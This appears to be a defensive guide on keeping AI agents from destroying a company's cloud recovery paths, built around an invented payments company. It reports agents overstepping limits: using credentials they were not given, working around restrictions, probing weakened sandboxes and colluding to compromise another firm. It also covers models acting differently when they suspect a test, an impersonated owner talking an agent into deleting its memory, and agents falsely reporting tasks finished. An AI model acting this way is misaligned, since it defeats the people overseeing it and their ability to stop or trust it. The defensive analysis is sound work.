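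For backups elsewhere, the NCSC suggests printing the master key as text or a QR code and keeping it in a safe. An agent can't delete the printed key, but anyone who opens the safe and obtains a backup can read all of the company's data. It therefore makes sense to split the key among several people or store it away from the backups.

### Personal data that the company must erase

European data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. PocketOS held the names and bookings of people who rented cars, and DataTalks.Club held students' homework. A company can delete a person's data from its live database in a minute, but nobody can delete it from a locked backup until the lock expires.

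The simplest solution is to keep locked backups for only a short time. If they expire after 35 days, a customer's data is gone from all of them five weeks after it is erased from the live database. But a short retention period leaves less time to notice damaged data. Financial records may have to be kept for seven years, and they should go in a separate vault so that the company doesn't keep everyone's data that long.

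The company also needs a list of the customers whose data it has deleted. Without one, restoring last month's backup brings back every customer record deleted since then. The list can use customer numbers instead of names, and staff should use it to delete those records again before they reconnect the restored database to anything else. The list has to be stored outside the database, where an agent that damages the data can't also damage the list.

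Some companies encrypt each person's data with a separate key and delete the key when the person asks for erasure. This makes the data unreadable in every backup at once, including the locked ones. But an agent that can delete those keys can also destroy every customer's record, and if the keys are backed up, erased data can be recovered. The method is probably worth the trouble only for companies that must keep backups of sensitive data for a long time.

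Whether a delay of 35 days is acceptable depends on the country and the kind of data. A company should ask its lawyers before it locks a vault in compliance mode, because after the grace period nobody can lower the vault's minimum retention period.

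## Anthropic's 2026 findings: agents that used credentials they had not been given

The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a token it had found in an unrelated file. The easiest response is to instruct the agent to use only the credentials it was given and to leave the emergency accounts alone. This probably prevents some accidents, but whether a company can rely on it depends on what agents do when a restriction keeps them from finishing a task. Anthropic published evidence on this in October and November 2026.

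### Restrictions that got in the way

On October 9, Anthropic described unintended actions by its model Claude, both in evaluations and in the company's own daily use. It sorted them into four groups: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of Claude's own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

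*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary on a forum for PyTorch developers, notes that the detailed cases arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection, none of which involved attacking anything. In most of the cases, Claude could not finish the task as set and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. This is a share of the cases Anthropic reported, so a company cannot use it to estimate how often its own agents will work around restrictions.

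Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September, which happened during hacking exercises. In September, it thought the conduct in those incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack. The October cases are milder, but they are closer to the work of an agent that manages a company's cloud. Their impact was low partly because of what the restrictions protected. An agent that gets around a fee costs someone a little money, but an equally persistent agent that used an emergency account to get around a sign-in rule could do far more harm.

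Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some of the failures by stating more clearly which systems a task covered, which actions it allowed and where the network boundary lay. This is the best argument for written instructions, but people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and on classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's actions. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it confirms its security and monitoring measures.

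### A sandbox that was weak on purpose

The November findings include rates from a test of models in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a program away from everything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside. In a sound sandbox, a model that would use an outside credential might produce the same result as one that would ignore it. Weakening the sandbox lets testers see which models use what they can reach.

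Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, both earlier models. The results matter beyond the organizations approved to use Mythos, because the generally available Fable is the same underlying model with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

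The drop from 39% is far too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% could be. In a test with 1,000 scenarios per model, that gap would be two scenarios, and Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 per model to be confident that the difference was real. A company should treat the two newer models as equal on this point.

A model that rarely uses credentials it was not given may still be careless in other ways, such as doing what a malicious user asks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in agent tests without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model compared.

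### What 3.1% adds up to

Suppose an agent has a 3.1% chance of using an outside credential each time it has the opportunity, and that the opportunities are independent. The chance of at least one use in *n* opportunities is

1 − (1 − 0.031)^*n*.

The chance of at least one occurrence is about 50% after 22 opportunities and about 96% after 100. To keep it to 1% over 100 opportunities, the company would need an agent with a rate of about 0.01% per opportunity, roughly 300 times lower than the rate in the test.

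The 96% figure is an illustration, and a company should not use it to forecast its own agents' behavior, because Anthropic built the test so that outside credentials were within reach. An agent may go months without finding one on a well-kept system, or find several in an afternoon on a messy one. The test also counted files together with credentials, and few stray credentials open an emergency account.

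The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Suppose 3.1% of situations always lead the agent to take the credential and the rest never do. If the agent then meets the same situation every night for 100 nights, the chance of at least one use is still 3.1%. Agents can also influence each other. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how to interrupt AI systems, describes a July 2026 test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate although they were supposed to be isolated. Some 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. A calculation that treated the 1,200 agents' risks as independent would have misjudged the risk of that incident.

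Anthropic has also published a much lower figure for an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found certain unwanted actions, all aimed at finishing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task may take hundreds. At 0.01% per completion, a task with 200 completions has about a 2% chance of including such an action. The two figures are therefore closer than they look, although this does not confirm the 3.1% because the tests count different things.

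Both 3% and 96% are too high for an emergency credential that opens the whole system, so the difference between them hardly affects the decision. The company can avoid depending on either rate by keeping the credential where no agent can get it.

### When a model suspects a test

A test measures ordinary behavior only if the model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what Anthropic disclosed about this for Mythos 5.2. In a separate set of automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. The score was high enough to mean that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

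cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way the awareness changes the model's behavior, or by how much. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios too, and never took an outside credential when it did. All of the uses would then come from the other 57%, and the rate among those would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%. If it suspected a test in 90% of scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 31%, not far below that of Mythos 5.

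A model that believes it is in a simulation may also make the opposite error and think that nothing it takes belongs to anyone. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic tested a similar possibility by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation cannot fully explain its conduct. Nobody has published the same test for Mythos 5.2 and stray credentials.

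These findings do not mean that the model is dangerous in the sense Anthropic mainly worries about. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a critical reading of the company's safety document, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. But that judgment concerns catastrophic harm, and a company can lose its only way back into its cloud in an incident that Anthropic would not call a catastrophe.

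### Why an instruction is not a barrier

A barrier can block actions that an instruction only makes less likely. Anthropic reviewed its own tests of unreleased models, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that where the company had used its sandbox tools, no model broke through the boundary to reach prohibited outside resources. Where someone had misconfigured a sandbox, models used the gap but compromised nothing outside. The models behaved less consistently than the properly configured sandboxes did.

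Barriers also have flaws. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. But an engineer can repair such a flaw and test the repair. Rewriting an instruction that an agent ignored may help, though no one can be sure until the agent next meets a similar obstacle.

As a remedy, Anthropic built a classifier that runs outside the model and detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much better than an alarm alone, but a detector can miss things, so a company should use one in addition to removing the credential.

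Instructions are still worth writing because they help agents avoid honest mistakes. But they should be general, because if they name the emergency accounts and the folder to avoid, an attacker who obtains them learns where to look.

### A stranger with the owner's name

An agent can also fail by obeying too readily. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, then had 20 researchers try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had an owner who was supposed to be in charge of it. One agent, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from a different developer.

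A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again.

In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the display name and a plausible tone as proof of identity. It began preparing a shutdown, and on the researcher's orders it deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its description of itself. The researcher also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrator access.

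This is one agent in one experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Other attempts at manipulation in the same study failed, and one agent warned another that a researcher was using social engineering. But Ash's case is hard to dismiss as a lack of caution, because Ash had identified the same trick earlier. Its caution depended on a conversation that the new channel did not include.

Shapira and colleagues say that putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would help in part on Discord, but it is harder where an agent works across many services with no common ID. These agents could also edit every file in their workspace, including their operating instructions, which were among the files the impostor had Ash change. An ID rule stored there would therefore offer little protection, because another convincing impostor could have the agent delete it.

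The source of an agent's instructions can be just as insecure. In another case, Ash agreed to write a "constitution" with a researcher and saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit it. Later additions led Ash to try to shut down other agents and remove people from the server. A company that keeps its emergency rules for agents on a wiki page has much the same problem, because any employee who can edit the page can change what the agents are told to do.

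Ash could not enforce its own decisions either. Under pressure from someone it had offended, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered each new person who wrote to it. It had no way to mute the channel. Over more than an hour, Ash had promised to leave the server, but when the real Chris told it to stay, it agreed at once. It was right to obey him, but it changed course on the basis of a message alone, which an impostor could also send.

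### Orders that do not go through the agent

An emergency order should therefore go to a control service outside the agent. The person on call signs the order with a hardware key. The service checks the signature, then revokes the agent's tokens, ends its process and cuts its network connection. The agent never has to judge whether the order is genuine, so it cannot be fooled by a display name, and it has no opportunity to refuse. Like the approvals in Podala Narasimha's design, the signature should cover one exact order and expire. Since real orders never arrive by chat, the company can also tell its agents to treat any chat request for administrator rights as false.

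Authentication and enforcement are both necessary. If a company verifies an order and then passes it to the agent as a message, it still depends on the agent to comply. A reliable off switch that accepts a display name as proof of identity would let a stranger turn off the agents that keep the company's systems running.

Some orders need stricter checks than others. Perez compares the problem to an escalator, where anyone may press the red stop button because stopping is usually safe. Similarly, one authorized person is enough to stop an agent, but a quorum should approve any order that gives someone access, restores an agent's permissions or changes who is in charge.

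Someone also has to confirm that the agent has stopped. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the system's state showed they had not, so the control service should check the machine directly instead of asking the agent. Perez adds that stopping the activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere. An agent may have started a second copy of itself, scheduled a job for the night or handed part of the task to another agent, so the service needs a list of everywhere the agent's work can continue.

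Many organizations lack such controls. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and they found no stop in about 80% of them. Where the system was an agent and a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually the technical means to stop it rather than the legal authority. Hugging Face's own defenses stopped the July intrusion before anyone at the company knew whose agents were involved.

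## A worked design for a company whose agents run its cloud

A stop order that bypasses the agent works only if someone can still sign in to give it. At the start of this example, Larkspur, an invented payments company in Dublin, cannot be sure that anyone could. It has 40 employees, six of them engineers, and AI agents run most of its cloud. The prices and working times are also invented, but the session lifetimes come from Amazon's and Microsoft's documentation.

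### Larkspur before the changes

Larkspur has one Entra directory and one AWS organization, with a management account, a production account and a test account. Its servers are in Ireland. One code repository describes its servers and roles, and a pipeline with administrator rights in all three accounts applies every change that someone merges there. It has four kinds of agent:

- The operations agent has administrator rights in the production account. It repairs faults and manages the company's internet domain.
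- The deployment agent writes infrastructure code. It can merge a change once a second agent has reviewed it.
- The helpdesk agent resets passwords and second factors for staff who are not Entra administrators, and runs the office phone system. It signs in as an ordinary application, so Entra's limits on registered agents do not apply to it.
- Coding agents run on all six engineers' laptops.

The company has four ways to recover, plus the alarm and phones it needs to use them:

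- *Entra emergency accounts.* These need a hardware key from the office safe, a laptop, a network connection and the group that exempts them from sign-in policies.
- *AWS emergency users.* These are in the management account. They need passwords, second-factor devices and roles in production that trust them.
- *The management account's root user.* This needs a password and a second factor. Anyone who can read the company's mail and answer its phone can reset both.
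- *Backups.* A locked vault holds them, but the encryption key is in the production account. Two of three approvers, who sign in through Entra, can open the vault to another account.
- *The alarm and the phones.* A program in production watches for emergency sign-ins and emails the on-call engineer, who gathers people over the office phone system.

### The reach audit

The audit begins with a list of everything the agents can do. The auditor adds whatever those permissions would let them gain, then whatever the additions would let them gain, until a pass adds nothing. If *R*₀ is the starting list, each pass computes

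*R*ᵢ₊₁ = *R*ᵢ ∪ {*x* : the items in *R*ᵢ, used together, give control of *x*}.

Larkspur audits its agents as if one intruder had all their permissions, because two of them together could allow a takeover of the root user. The operations agent can redirect the company's mail by editing the domain's records, and the helpdesk agent can forward the company's phone calls. Neither can take over the root user alone, but both read the same support tickets, so an attacker could mislead both with one ticket. The audit follows Podala Narasimha's principle that every control must hold even when an attacker fully controls the agent.

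An agent needs every part of a recovery path to use it, but only one part to block it.

| Route | How an agent gets there | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Production rights | The operations agent already has them | Delete the backup key, or the roles that emergency users need |
| Merging code that edits roles | The deployment agent merges it and the pipeline applies it | Delete the AWS emergency users, or create one for an attacker |
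| Password-reset mail and calls | Two agents manage the domain and the phones | Take over the root user |
| Approvers' accounts | The helpdesk agent resets two of the three | Open the backups to an attacker's account |
| The alarm | The operations agent stops the program or diverts its mail | Hide any of the other changes |
| An engineer's open session | A coding agent runs commands on her laptop | Delete the Entra emergency accounts, if she is a Global Administrator at the time |

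Larkspur fails on every path. The Entra accounts do best, since an agent can reach them only through an open session.

### Changing the design

Larkspur starts with its permission rules because changing them costs no money. It moves the code for the management account, the emergency roles and the agents' own roles into a second repository. Two people must approve each change there by touching a hardware key, and a separate pipeline that no agent can edit then applies it. The old pipeline loses its rights in the management account. A deny policy protects the emergency roles, the sign-in settings and the vault's approval team from everyone who works in production.

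The same policy stops agents from creating users or roles and from starting a server under a role more powerful than their own. Otherwise the operations agent could give itself a second identity that nobody would think to stop. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises organizations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. These rules close the route through merged code. If Larkspur makes five such changes a week and each waits three hours for reviewers, the delays total 15 hours a week.

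The next change is a separate recovery organization in AWS, with its systems in Frankfurt and its own directory from another vendor. Five approvers have accounts in that directory, and any three can open the backups. The separate directory closes the route through the approvers' accounts, but someone has to remove departing staff from it by hand, because linking it to Entra would let the helpdesk agent back in. New backups go into a vault that uses Amazon's encryption key, so the operations agent has no key to delete. At an assumed €0.05 per GB, storing 2,000 GB costs €100 a month.

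Larkspur then buys eight hardware keys and four laptops that never run agents. One key and one laptop go into the office safe, and another pair goes into a safe at the company's lawyers' office. The on-call engineer takes a third pair home. The fourth laptop stays in the office for administrative work, and the approvers keep the other five keys. Each key has a PIN that is not in the safe, so a burglar cannot use the key immediately. Entra now lets everyday administrators sign in only from these laptops, which removes the most dangerous permissions from sessions that a coding agent can use. The equipment costs about €2,400, and engineers will complain about switching laptops.

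Larkspur pays an outside monitoring company €30 a month to watch the sign-in logs and phone two people when the alarm goes off. The program in production also sends this company a message every five minutes, and three missed messages set off the alarm. An agent that silences the program causes an alert within about 15 minutes, although a network fault will sometimes cause a false alarm. Larkspur sends an alert for every use of emergency access. AWS suggests sending one when someone uses that access outside a recorded emergency, but Larkspur's agents can create incident records, so an agent could suppress such an alert by declaring an emergency.

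The root user's reset messages need a domain and a phone that agents don't manage. AWS recommends an email list and a shared phone number that security administrators monitor. An agent might be able to edit that list if Larkspur kept it in its main directory, so the company registers a second domain with another registrar and runs its mail from the recovery directory. It also buys two mobile phones on different networks. This costs about €20 a month, plus €15 a year for the domain. Somebody must renew the domain on time, because a stranger who bought it after it lapsed would receive the reset mail.

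Finally, the company moves the programs that run the agents out of production and into a separate AWS account that no agent administers. Without this change, the operations agent could restart itself after someone stopped it. The services for the whole design cost about €1,800 a year, which is probably less than the cost of the staff time the design takes.

### How long access outlasts a revocation

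Disabling an account prevents new sign-ins but may leave existing sessions open for hours. The AWS figures come from AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center* and an AWS security blog post. The Entra figures come from Microsoft's pages on revoking access and on continuous access evaluation (CAE), which lets Entra notify a service to stop accepting a token.

| Access | Lifetime | After an administrator revokes it |
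|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 1 hour by default, up to 12 | Continues until it expires, unless a policy denies its requests |
| Identity Center sign-in | Up to 90 days | Ends immediately if the administrator deletes the session |
| AWS application opened through Identity Center | 1 hour, renewed automatically | Ends within about 30 minutes |
| Ordinary Entra token | 1 hour by default | Works until it expires |
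| Entra token with CAE | Up to 28 hours | Stops almost at once, or within about 15 minutes |
| Website session opened through Entra | Set by the website | Only the website can end it |

Some sessions fall outside this table. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, can have extended sessions of up to 90 days that are separate from the other kinds, so staff should check for them separately. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that some temporary credentials last up to 36 hours, and that the methods it describes cannot restrict temporary credentials created by a root user.

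CAE works only with services that support it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) examined its coverage in September and found it "considerably less rosy" than Microsoft's version. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE for applications, including agents that sign in as applications, covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, and the developer has to turn it on.

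Continuous access evaluation (CAE) does not cover managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft manages. According to a 2024 Microsoft support answer, changes to a managed identity's groups or roles can take several hours to take effect, because Microsoft's systems cache the old information for about a day. A managed identity leaves no secret in a file for someone to find, but the helpdesk agent can reset people's accounts, so Larkspur prefers to be able to cut off its access quickly. It runs the agent as an application with CAE turned on and keeps the private key in a hardware device.

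Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how an administrator can also mark an application as compromised, which revokes its access. A sign-in policy can then block the application from signing in again. Removing an agent from a group is a poor emergency measure because services such as Exchange may take up to a day to apply the change, according to Microsoft.

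AWS's button for revoking a role's active sessions blocks only sessions that began before someone pressed it or within roughly the next 30 seconds, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. An agent that can still assume the role can start another session after that. The button also works by adding a policy to the role, so another agent with permission to edit roles could remove that policy.

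Larkspur instead prepares a policy that denies every action to its agents, and keeps it in the management account, ready to attach. The policy identifies agents by a label that AWS calls a source identity. Nobody can change the label during a session, and it stays with the agent when the agent switches roles. An explicit denial is also safer than removing permissions, because a storage service may have given the agent access separately.

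### The order of an emergency

Suppose the outside alarm wakes the on-call engineer at 2 a.m. because an agent is deleting things in production. She takes out the clean laptop and works in this order:

1. *Stop the agents' credentials.* She attaches the prepared policy, disables the helpdesk agent in Entra and shuts down the machines the agents run on, without deleting them. She also cancels the key that lets the agents use their AI model. An agent without a model can't choose its next action, although a command it has already started may continue.
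2. *Confirm that open sessions have ended.* She checks the logs for any agent request that succeeded after the policy took effect, which can take a few minutes. She also looks for access keys, users and scheduled jobs that the agents created, since these may keep working without them.
3. *Secure the backups.* A colleague checks that last night's backup arrived, that the vault's settings have not changed and that nobody has an approval request open.
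4. *Repair.* People rebuild the damaged systems with new credentials and restore the data.

Engineers stop the agent before they repair the damage, even with customers waiting, because an agent that is still running may treat the repair as a fault. For example, if the operations agent deleted a role because it looked unused, it may well delete the role again after an engineer recreates it.

The backups can wait until the third step because the vault is locked. A company without a locked vault should have a second person protect the backups while the first stops the agents. Locked backups still expire, so if Larkspur keeps them for 35 days and the damage began 33 days ago, the last clean copy has less than two days left and someone has to restore it elsewhere immediately.

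Stopping the agents limits further damage and keeps them from undoing the repair, but this design will not save a database that an agent can delete in nine seconds.

The first step is different if a coding agent is working in an engineer's session, because denying all of Larkspur's agents by their label would miss it. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* gives a procedure for cutting off one person:

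1. Add the person's user ID to a deny policy.
2. Remove all of the person's role assignments.
3. Disable the account in the company's main directory, which here is Entra.
4. Delete the person's active session in Identity Center.
5. Disable the person in Identity Center.
6. Leave the deny policy in place for at least 12 hours, until every old role session has expired.

If someone disables a user in Identity Center before deleting the session, the console can no longer end that session. An administrator then has to enable the user again, delete the session and disable the user once more. At Larkspur, the engineer with the compromised session may also be the one on call, so she has a second user for on-call work to avoid locking herself out.

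Somebody also has to decide when the agents may return. Existing law gives little help. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements to stop AI systems in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could start again. Under Larkspur's own rules, staff keep the logs and the agents' disks, two people approve the restart, and the agents have read-only access for the first week.

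### Testing both ways

Every quarter, an Entra policy blocks five employees' everyday accounts for four hours so that they can practice emergency access. Without using the office phones, they have to fetch a key and laptop from one of the safes, sign in to Entra and AWS, attach the stop policy to the test account, and restore last night's backup in Frankfurt. One administrator stays signed in solely to end the drill if it goes wrong.

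Larkspur allows 15 minutes to stop the agents, 45 minutes to get administrator access and four hours to produce a database whose payment totals match the bank's. Stopping the agents has the shortest limit because the on-call engineer already has a laptop and key at home. The drills take 80 working hours a year.

AWS recommends a separate procedure for each kind of failure, partly so that staff are less tempted to use emergency access for everything. Larkspur prints each procedure on one page and varies the drill. In one version, the part of AWS that changes policies is down, so the team cannot attach the stop policy and has to shut down the agents' machines instead.

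The second test checks whether agents can damage the recovery paths. Running it in production would be reckless, because a successful attempt would remove a real path. Larkspur instead builds a small copy of its setup in a spare AWS organization and a trial Entra directory, with dummy emergency accounts and a spare domain. A tester signs in with only the agents' permissions and tries every route in the audit table, such as deleting an emergency role, redirecting the reset mail and resetting an approver's account.

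For each test, the tester first makes the change as an administrator, which must succeed, then reverses it and tries again with the agents' permissions, which must fail. Without the first step, a mistyped role name would produce an error that the tester could mistake for a successful block. The tester also confirms that the refused attempt appears in the logs. Since the copy can drift from the real system, a script with read-only access compares their policies every night.

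A tester can try only the routes that somebody has thought of. Larkspur therefore also gives an agent the same permissions in the copy, cuts the copy off from the internet, and tells the agent to prevent people from getting back in. The Directorate likewise recommends regularly testing whether agents can bypass safeguards. Even if the agent fails every time, a route may still exist. An agent with a 3% chance of success on each independent run would fail all of 100 runs about 5% of the time. A model that suspects a test may also behave differently. For both reasons, the audit of permissions should carry more weight than the agent's failure to find a route.

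### Official guidance and binding rules

The new design still conflicts with the Directorate's advice never to give agents broad access. Larkspur's operations agent can change almost anything in a live payments system. The advice is not binding, but the company should take the conflict seriously, because better recovery does not make the agent's daily work less risky.

The Microsoft system that Malik and colleagues describe is a closer fit, because its agents hand changes to fixed scripts. Its elevated rights for configuration changes last at most eight hours. If Larkspur copied this, some repairs at night would wait for a person. As an easier first step, Larkspur should immediately stop the operations agent from deleting databases without human approval, which the Directorate recommends requiring for critical records.

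The design does better on the Directorate's other recommendations. Agents cannot write to the logs, and people can stop them from outside, as recommended in a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) that called for ways to interrupt or halt agents. The Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends backups that are recent, tested and protected from unauthorized access, modification and deletion. It also recommends that automated responses to an incident be approved in advance, narrow in scope and reversible. Although a person attaches Larkspur's stop policy, the policy would meet that standard too, since staff can detach it and it affects only agents.

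Larkspur is a payments company in the EU, so it must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Under Article 12, a financial company that restores backups on its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the originals. The company must protect those systems from unauthorized access, test its recovery procedures periodically and check data integrity after a recovery.

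Larkspur's old plan to restore into the production account would not have met the separation rule. The recovery organization is logically separate from production, and Larkspur has a good argument that it is physically separate too, because it is in Frankfurt while production runs in Ireland. Both regions are still Amazon's, so Larkspur should ask its lawyers or its regulator whether this separation is enough. The quarterly restore and the comparison with the bank's totals help meet the testing and integrity rules.

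The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". An agent managing a payments company's servers is probably not high-risk under the Act, but it too should stop safely. If the stop policy takes effect while an agent is moving customer records between databases, the records may be left split between the two. Larkspur's engineers should write such jobs so that they can be resumed or reversed after an interruption.

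### What an agent can still reach

After the changes, the audit gives a different table.

| Route | What now blocks the agent | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Production rights | The deny policy and the locked vault | Damage live systems |
| Merging code that edits roles | A separate repository and two human approvers | Propose a harmful change and describe it misleadingly |
| Password-reset mail and calls | A second domain and two mobile phones | Disrupt ordinary mail and calls |
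| Approvers' accounts | A separate directory | Lock approvers out of their everyday accounts |
| The alarm | An outside monitoring company | Silence the program in production for about 15 minutes |
| An engineer's open session | Administrator sign-in only on clean laptops | Use her everyday permissions |

The table is correct only on the day of the audit, because a new agent, or an existing one with a new permission, can reopen a route. So Larkspur repeats the audit every month and whenever it changes an agent's role.

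The providers can still block every path. A billing dispute or a mistaken suspension could close both of Larkspur's AWS organizations at once. Larkspur should at least pay their bills with different cards, since one expired card could otherwise put both at risk. It should also keep a weekly copy of its most important data with another provider. An outage at Microsoft would disable the Entra emergency accounts, though the AWS emergency users should still work.

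People can also be deceived. An agent under an attacker's influence could email three approvers about an urgent restore, or describe a harmful role change as a small cleanup. Before they agree, approvers should call the requester on one of the two mobile phones and read the exact change instead of the agent's summary. These checks will sometimes fail, particularly at night, when a caller who sounds like the head of engineering says customers cannot pay.
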